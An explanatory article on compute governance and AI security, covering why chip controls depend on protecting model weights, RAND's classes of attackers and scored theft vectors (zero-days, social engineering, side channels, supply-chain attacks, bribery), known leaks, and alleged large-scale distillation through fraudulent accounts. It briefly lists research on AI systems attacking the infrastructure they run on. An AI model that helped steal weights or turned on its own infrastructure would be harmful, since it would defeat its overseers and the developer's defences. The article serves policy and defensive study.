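# Security of AI systems in compute governance: threats to model weights, chips and data centres, and the policies built on them

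## Why does governing AI computing power depend on security?

Compute governance is policy that acts on artificial intelligence (AI) through the supply, location and use of the chips that AI needs. "Compute" means processing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Governments already practise compute governance. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and several countries have spent public money on chip factories or on computing time for academics. Compute governance depends on security because someone who steals a finished model does not need the chips that produced it, and because a rule that a chip is meant to enforce works only if nobody can tamper with the chip.

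### Models, chips and the aims of security

Current AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine the weights with an input to produce an output. During training, chips process vast quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. Training a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model. When a person types a question, chips apply the weights to it and compute an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a product with millions of users requires an enormous amount in total. Training and inference both take place mostly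 in data centres, industrial buildings that give the chips power, cooling and fast connections to one another.

Security specialists usually divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read secrets such as model weights. Integrity means that nobody can alter data, software or hardware without authority, for example by planting a hidden behaviour in a model. Availability means that a system works when its owners need it, which an attack on a data centre's power supply would prevent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) cites all three aims when it lists security among the capacities that AI governance requires. It defines security as protecting the components of AI systems from unauthorised access, use or tampering.

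### Why regulators reach for the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for compute governance. Its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other bodies. The paper argues that developers make AI from data, algorithms and compute, and that only compute is a physical thing a government can find, withhold and count. The argument rests on four properties of compute.

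Compute is detectable because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. Facilities have grown a great deal since. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws forty times as much power as that machine, at about $38 billion. Analysts can also estimate the capacity of sites abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which models run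 inside it.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip busy with one person's computation cannot run another's, whereas published data and algorithms spread at almost no cost. In practice, smuggling makes it harder to control who gets chips. An analysis of trade records in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having reached China through Malaysia.

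Computing power is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, so legislators can set numerical thresholds. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had passed that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and projected from the trend that about thirty models would have passed it by the start of 2027.

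The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips at the time of the paper, but it now faces growing competition in chip design from the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs and Broadcom ships. The total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

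Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility is knowing who develops and deploys advanced AI, for example by making cloud companies report very large jobs or by keeping an international register of chips. Allocation is changing who gets compute, through subsidies for public-interest research or through export controls. Enforcement is making sure people follow the rules, and the paper discusses limiting how fast chips can communicate with one another, letting an authority restrict chips remotely, and requiring several parties to consent to a training run. The authors disagreed among themselves about which of these ideas would be desirable, and several needed basic research before anyone could try them.

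### How a stolen model escapes a limit on chips

The same paper rates compute "high" on all four properties. It rates the trained model low on detectability, low on quantifiability and medium on excludability. A government that controls chips therefore has strong control over the training of a model but weak control over the model once it is trained.

A rival who wants to reproduce a model's weights must assemble the compute, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into them, but a thief who has copied the weights needs only enough chips for inference and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND on how to protect weights, gave this as its reason for focusing on them.

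Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should regulate training, partly because a copied model is easy to run. Hackers or insiders could steal even an unreleased model and run it where no regulator would notice, so rules on deployment alone would come too late. But the risk of theft also means that controls on training protect no better than the developer's own security does. An export rule may keep a hundred thousand chips out of a country and still achieve little if that country's intelligence service can copy a model that someone else trained on that many chips.

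Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrates the size of the saving. Its training run was the largest known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one H100 chip working for one hour) and cost about $490 million, at a rental price close to $2 per chip per hour. Sastry and colleagues suggest that running a single copy of a trained model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Suppose a thief needs 36 chips, rents them at the same price and runs them day and night for a year.

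| | H100-hours | Cost at about $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million |
| One copy for a year on 36 chips | 315,000 | $0.63 million |
| One copy for a year on 360 chips | 3.15 million | $6.3 million |

On these figures, the compute used for training would keep one copy running for about 780 years. The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI relied partly on vague public statements by xAI, and "a few dozen" chips comes from a general remark made in 2024, not a measurement of Grok 4. To allow for this, the table's last row assumes that the copy needs ten times as many chips, and a year of use still costs little more than one per cent of the training bill. The calculation leaves out the wages of the engineers a thief would have to employ, but these would not make up the difference.

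Retail prices support the same conclusion. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens (word fragments the model produces) for GPT-6 Astra, according to Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*. At that price, $490 million would buy nearly ten trillion tokens, and a thief running a stolen copy would not pay OpenAI's profit margin. Two years earlier, RAND's report gave much lower training costs: a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Its estimate for inference (running a trained model) was under half a cent per thousand tokens.

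Someone who steals a model's weights also gains more than the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A thief avoids paying for the failed experiments as well as the final run, but cannot learn from the weights alone how to build the next model.

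A shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop a thief from running a single copy of a stolen model. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so many capable chips belong to other owners, some of whom rent them out. Serving a large public would be harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026. Anyone who wanted to run a stolen model for a comparable public would need data centres that are visible to satellites and that export rules can deprive of chips. Chip controls also keep some effect over time. Epoch AI calculates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year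 since 2020, so a stolen model soon falls behind, and a thief without their own chips has to steal again to keep up.

Theft undermines limits on who may have a capability much more than limits on how widely someone may use it. But limits on wide use do little to help when one copy of a model is enough to do the damage. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps to design a new pathogen, where the design can spread everywhere even if the model ran in only one place.

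### Protecting AI assets and trusting policy hardware

So far security has meant protecting AI assets (weights, the know-how behind them, chips and data centres) from thieves and saboteurs. The owner and the government broadly share this goal, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it. The owner controls the building, chooses the staff and can call the police.

Compute governance also needs security against the people who hold the chips. Several proposals would build rules into the hardware, so that a chip reports on its own use or blocks certain work. The person the rule constrains then has physical access to the chip, as much time as they like to tamper with it, and perhaps the help of a state laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such features might be most valuable where nobody can rely on legal remedies, which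 is also where the military or economic reward for secretly disabling them is greatest. Protection against tampering may therefore need to be unusually reliable. The paper mentions defences such as chips that deactivate themselves or delete their data.

The difference matters when judging a policy. An adversary gains a model if a developer's defences fail, whereas a government whose chip defences fail without anyone noticing will keep relying on a limit that no longer exists. It may also have given up other precautions because it trusted that limit.

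Some technology would serve both governance and security. The 2024 version of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* includes the open problem of how to ensure that a model's code and weights run only with a licence that the chip itself verifies. A solution would enforce a rule about approved chips and make stolen weights much less useful to anyone without those chips. The paper also lists as an open question how secure the existing protected areas on AI chips are.

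Even a policy that requires no special hardware creates sensitive information that needs protection. Regulators rely on companies to report where their clusters are and how they use them, and Sastry and colleagues warn that these records could become a prime target for espionage. A register of the world's AI chips would also be as useful to saboteurs as to inspectors.

### How the meaning of "AI security" widened

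For much of the 2010s, researchers used the phrase "AI security" more narrowly, chiefly for attacks on a model's behaviour. They focused especially on adversarial inputs, such as an image with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers also studied corrupted training data, and bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later compiled catalogues of such attacks. RAND drew on these catalogues in 2024 but did not organise its report around them, because it was asking who could steal model weights and left attacks on integrity and availability to others.

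By 2026 the term covered far more. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty people from industry, government and research about what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest for importance. The ten leading items also included tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, a system of permissions for AI agents (models that act on their own in other computer systems), and methods for getting AI to write safer code. Another item, the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on, ranked high for cost-effectiveness.

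The ranking records the opinions of a small group. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments and, as the paper discloses, might profit if clients took up its recommendations. RAND put the paper through independent review for that reason. Two of the authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, had also written RAND's 2024 report on model weights, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence of what the field needs.

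## How could a model's weights be stolen?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal the weights of a frontier model and estimates which classes of attacker could carry out each one. Most later work on the subject builds on it. RAND reused these classes in a report on protecting algorithmic insights, the technical knowledge that goes into making a model.

The authors interviewed 32 people, according to the methods chapter (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two experts on insider threats. The authors also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

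An attack vector is a route or technique that an attacker can use. RAND included vectors if it found evidence that somebody had used them successfully against a real system, or if most of the experts who commented on them thought them new but likely. The second criterion let in several attacks specific to AI. RAND also included a few advanced state techniques because several experts testified that such attacks had happened without leaving public evidence. The 2023 interim version of the report had identified about 40 vectors, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

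### Five classes of operation

RAND sorts operations into five operational capacity (OC) classes according to the people, time and money behind them. The classes are rough points on a continuous scale, and operations in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
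| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

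The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state also has infrastructure built for earlier operations, legal cover for its agents, and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

These sums are small compared with the value of the weights. An OC4 budget of $10 million is about 2 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4. An OC5 budget would be enough to pay for that training run twice, but it is only a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

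OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because it judged that stopping either requires a similar level of investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

### Nine kinds of attack

RAND sorts its attack vectors into nine overlapping categories. A real theft would probably combine several, for example by bribing someone to get into a building and exploiting a software flaw once inside.

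**Running unauthorised code** means making a computer carry out an attacker's commands. The cheapest way is to exploit a known flaw in software that the owner has not updated. Attackers got into LastPass, a password storage company, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. More capable attackers use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. RAND cites its own earlier study, in which the median zero-day stayed undiscovered by outsiders for five years.

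**Compromising existing credentials** means stealing or guessing the passwords and keys of people who have legitimate access. Much of this is social engineering, which means deceiving employees into letting the attacker in. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used such methods to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other companies. For $400 a month, criminals can rent a service that sends deceptive emails and gets past common forms of two-step login.

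**Undermining the access control system** means corrupting the mechanism that decides whom to let in. In 2011 attackers breached the company DigiNotar, which issued the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They made false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the basic encryption methods.

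**Bypassing the security system** depends on somebody else's mistake rather than on such skill. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token gave wider permission than intended. The weights of a frontier model took up terabytes at that time, so a leak of that size could have contained a full set. RAND is particularly worried about forgotten copies, such as snapshots left over from training or a researcher's temporary duplicate.

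**AI-specific attacks** exploit the software that developers use to build and run models, or the models' answers. Attackers once replaced a component in a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, with a malicious package that collected sensitive data from the machines of people who installed it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the study's lead author called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and blamed the rush to market.

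This category also includes model extraction, in which an attacker infers the weights from a large number of the model's answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models this way. Recovering all the weights would take vastly more queries, and RAND's experts rated the attack anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the answers, so it doesn't require recovering the weights.

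**Nontrivial access to data or networks** covers ways to get around a network's isolation. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, but people still carry data in and out of it. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that highly classified networks make unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year.

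Attackers could also steal information through side channels. A computer's power use, noise or timing varies with the calculation it is doing, and an eavesdropper can sometimes infer the data from these variations. Nevo describes a common encryption method that multiplies some numbers and squares others. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so a record of the power use can reveal the secret key. Researchers have used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside the room. Many experts think side channels are too slow to extract a whole model, but a stolen key might decrypt a copy that the thief obtains by other means.

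**Unauthorised physical access** ranges from deception to military force. Thieves disguised as night cleaners planted keystroke recorders in the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Robbers broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country. In the simpler cases, a capable attacker can limit its own risk by hiring local criminals who never learn whom they are working for.

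**Supply-chain attacks** reach a target through its supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to a Russian espionage group, the attackers hid a backdoor in software updates that about 18,000 organisations downloaded. They then chose more than 200 of these organisations for further attack, including Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Nevo, a human operator controlled each of these intrusions. Tampering with chips and other hardware before delivery is also a supply-chain attack.

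**Human intelligence** is traditional spying through bribery, extortion, planting an agent as a job applicant, or gaining a hold over the organisation by investing in it. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and her recruiters appealed to her political views rather than to greed. RAND stresses that recruiters can lie about who they are. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to campaign for openness or to want slower AI development.

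### What the scores measure

For each vector, the experts estimated the chance that one operation of a given class would succeed. They gave their own estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores, and then debated them in workshops. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The target is an average technology company at the lowest of RAND's five security levels, with only widely available protections. For attacks on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target has that defence.

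An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it does not obtain them. An example is gaining control of an office computer that can be used to reach a more sensitive system. Control of an office computer with no useful permissions does not count.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
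| A large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third-party code in the company's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
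| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| *Number of the 38 vectors with a score of 4 or 5* | *0* | *2* | *13* | *18* | *29* |

The last row is a count from RAND's full set of scores. The number of attacks likely to succeed rises from 2 at OC2 to 13 at OC3, but no single OC3 attacker has all 13 options, because each score describes the member of the class that is best at that attack. That may be a criminal gang for one attack and an employee for another.

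RAND concludes that eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for attackers in classes OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They are deliberate backdoors in security products, model extraction, side channels, evading alarms and electronic locks, breaking open tamper-resistant hardware, armed break-ins, planted job candidates, and leverage over the company itself. Military takeover would be a ninth, since it scores 1 for every class except OC5, where it scores 2. A company worried only about criminals can ignore these attacks, which is why RAND suspects many developers have not considered them.

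The scores combine an attacker's ability with its willingness. RAND thinks an army could seize a data centre without great difficulty, but is unlikely to try because of the enormous cost and likely retaliation. The peacetime score would therefore be a poor guide to the threat from a country already at war with the data centre's host country.

### One attempt and many

"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score of 1, which allows for any chance of success up to 20 per cent. The score also covers only a single attempt, and a valuable model may attract many. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 10 per cent each, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. At 2 per cent each, 20 attempts give a 33 per cent chance and 100 attempts give 87 per cent.

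Real attempts are not fully independent. Twenty attacks that rely on the same flaw will all fail once the company fixes it, so the formula overestimates the danger from one attacker who repeats the same method. It is more accurate when attackers use different methods.

The need for several steps, by contrast, lowers the chance of a theft. Suppose that a thief must get into the network, reach the weights and then move them out unnoticed, with a 50 per cent chance of success at each step. Each step would score 3, but the complete theft would succeed only 12.5 per cent of the time. Ten independent attempts at the complete theft would have a 74 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND's scores therefore cannot be used directly as the probability that someone steals a model, which could be higher or lower.

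Nevo applies the same kind of arithmetic to employees. Suppose a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 per cent. With ten people, the chance of a leak falls to about 18 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in 50 employees.

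### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, spying and access to isolated networks, which academics study less and fewer attackers attempt. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about state operations.

Experts disagreed most about side channels and large stocks of zero-days (secret software flaws). The number of zero-days matters because a layered defence can stop an attacker who knows two but may not stop one who knows fifty. A Chinese law requires people who discover flaws to tell the state before they tell the affected company, and RAND expects the Chinese government to have access to most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them. Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's guess that China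 holds "dozens or hundreds", though he says he does not know the number. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

Most experts agreed that nobody knows how feasible AI-specific attacks are. The experts also increasingly agreed that insiders are a major source of risk that deserves substantial effort, including employees who mean no harm but write down a password or misconfigure a server.

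### How far to trust the estimates

The scores are expert judgements, not success rates calculated from recorded attempts. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND chose scores to reflect what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It overruled experts only when known cases contradicted them, such as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

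Those known cases show that an attack can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Almost all of them involve banks, government agencies or ordinary technology companies, and failed attempts rarely make the news. The interviewees may also have had reasons to take the threat seriously, since many of them work in security. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the study, is chief executive of the security-testing company Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's web page about the study.

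RAND gives several reasons to think that its scores are too low. Attackers may know methods that the experts do not. An outsider who counts the full cost of developing an attack will overestimate what it costs a state, because the state can reuse the same tools against other targets. The analysis also assumes that the state is foreign and acts in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to use police powers or force against it.

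The score for an average technology company may be too high for a frontier developer that has invested heavily in security. RAND's examples of breaches at Google, Microsoft and US intelligence agencies show that such investment does not rule out a breach, but they do not show how much it reduces the risk.

Some of RAND's 2024 estimates may also be out of date. RAND said that seven vectors could change very quickly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific attacks. It gave distillation a score of only 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. If the agencies are right, RAND's scores for distillation now look low.

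### Leaks that have already happened

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared on the internet, though Meta had intended them only for researchers who applied for access. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

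Both developers had given copies to people outside the company, so the leaks are little evidence of how hard it is to steal weights that a developer keeps on its own servers. They do illustrate the danger from people with authorised access, and they show that a developer cannot recall a model once strangers have downloaded it.

There appears to be no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In late 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models were vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, according to *חשש בארה"ב*, an article from the Israeli news site ynet.

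The lack of a publicly known theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may also be unaware of a theft, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. The SolarWinds attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets.

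## Can a model's capabilities be taken without its weights?

A rival who cannot break into a developer's servers may still learn from the model's answers through distillation, which means training a new model on them. This requires little more than a customer account. The rival may also learn from the people who built the model. Stealing their algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the model, would help the rival build strong models of its own.

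### How distillation works

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model, the student, trains it on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. The developer prepares a large set of questions and tasks in an area where it wants the student to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher and discards the poor answers. Training on the rest makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question.

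Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described such a project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reported the case from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

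Besides answers, a teacher model can supply the reasoning behind them, which gives the student model a method to imitate. It can also grade the student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each, so a strong model that scores answers reliably is valuable even if the student never sees its own answers.

Distillation transfers selected skills, often to a smaller model that costs less to run. According to the Reuters review, it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The student's developer also doesn't obtain the teacher's training methods. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

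Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons. This is plausible, because a distiller wants useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals, but Anthropic's announcement cites no test of the claim.

### The accusations

In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models, apparently with much less computing power. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the charge more firmly in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee. It added that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's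 *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Anthropic gave more detail later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries sought | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
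|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

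MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of this traffic. DeepSeek attracted most of the public attention but accounts for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic believes the companies bought access from resellers who run networks of false accounts. One network included more than 20,000 accounts at once, and its traffic mixed distillation queries with those of unrelated customers. If 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would have fewer than 700, which might look like an ordinary programmer's use. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill.

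The US government also made this charge in April 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that coordinated campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). He said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

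A joint advisory issued in September 2026 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports an allegation that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

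On 30 September OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign that had tried since July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. The article also cites a later report, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models.

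### Replies and independent evidence

The Chinese embassy dismissed the White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. As of February 2026, DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations, according to Liu.

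Chinese officials took a milder line in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Critics also point out that the American developers are accused of training on other people's work without permission.

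The Reuters review in The Straits Times offers some independent support. In one paper it describes, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. In another, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to help train a model that coordinates coding agents. These papers show that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. But they are openly published, and are not evidence of fraudulent accounts or of the scale the accusers allege.

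Nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter, according to IBTimes UK. The developers making the accusations hold most of the evidence and compete with the companies they accuse. The federal advisory may not be independent confirmation either, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation behind it.

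Even if the allegations are true, it is not clear that anyone broke a law. Distillation itself is legal, and developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, so the clearest violation is a breach of contract. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft.

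### How much does a distiller gain?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much any of the accused companies gained from distillation. A good test would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results, but only the companies could do this for their own models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

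The queries are cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be $1.6 million at the $50 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. That is about a third of one per cent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Ten times as many tokens per exchange would bring the total to $16 million. Most of the distiller's spending is likely to go on training its own model.

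DeepSeek's low reported costs are weak evidence that it gained much from distillation. The company put the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts have estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

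Distillation matters for compute governance because part of the computation runs on the teacher model's chips, which belong to an American company or its cloud provider. A Chinese developer can in effect use hardware that export rules forbid it to buy. Anthropic nevertheless argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. It reasons that if Chinese progress depends on American models, that progress does not prove that clever engineering can make up for missing chips, and that distilling at scale takes advanced chips anyway. The second point holds for training the student model, but much less for collecting the teacher's answers. Anthropic has long supported export controls, and its argument would fail if distillation turned out to be a minor factor in Chinese progress.

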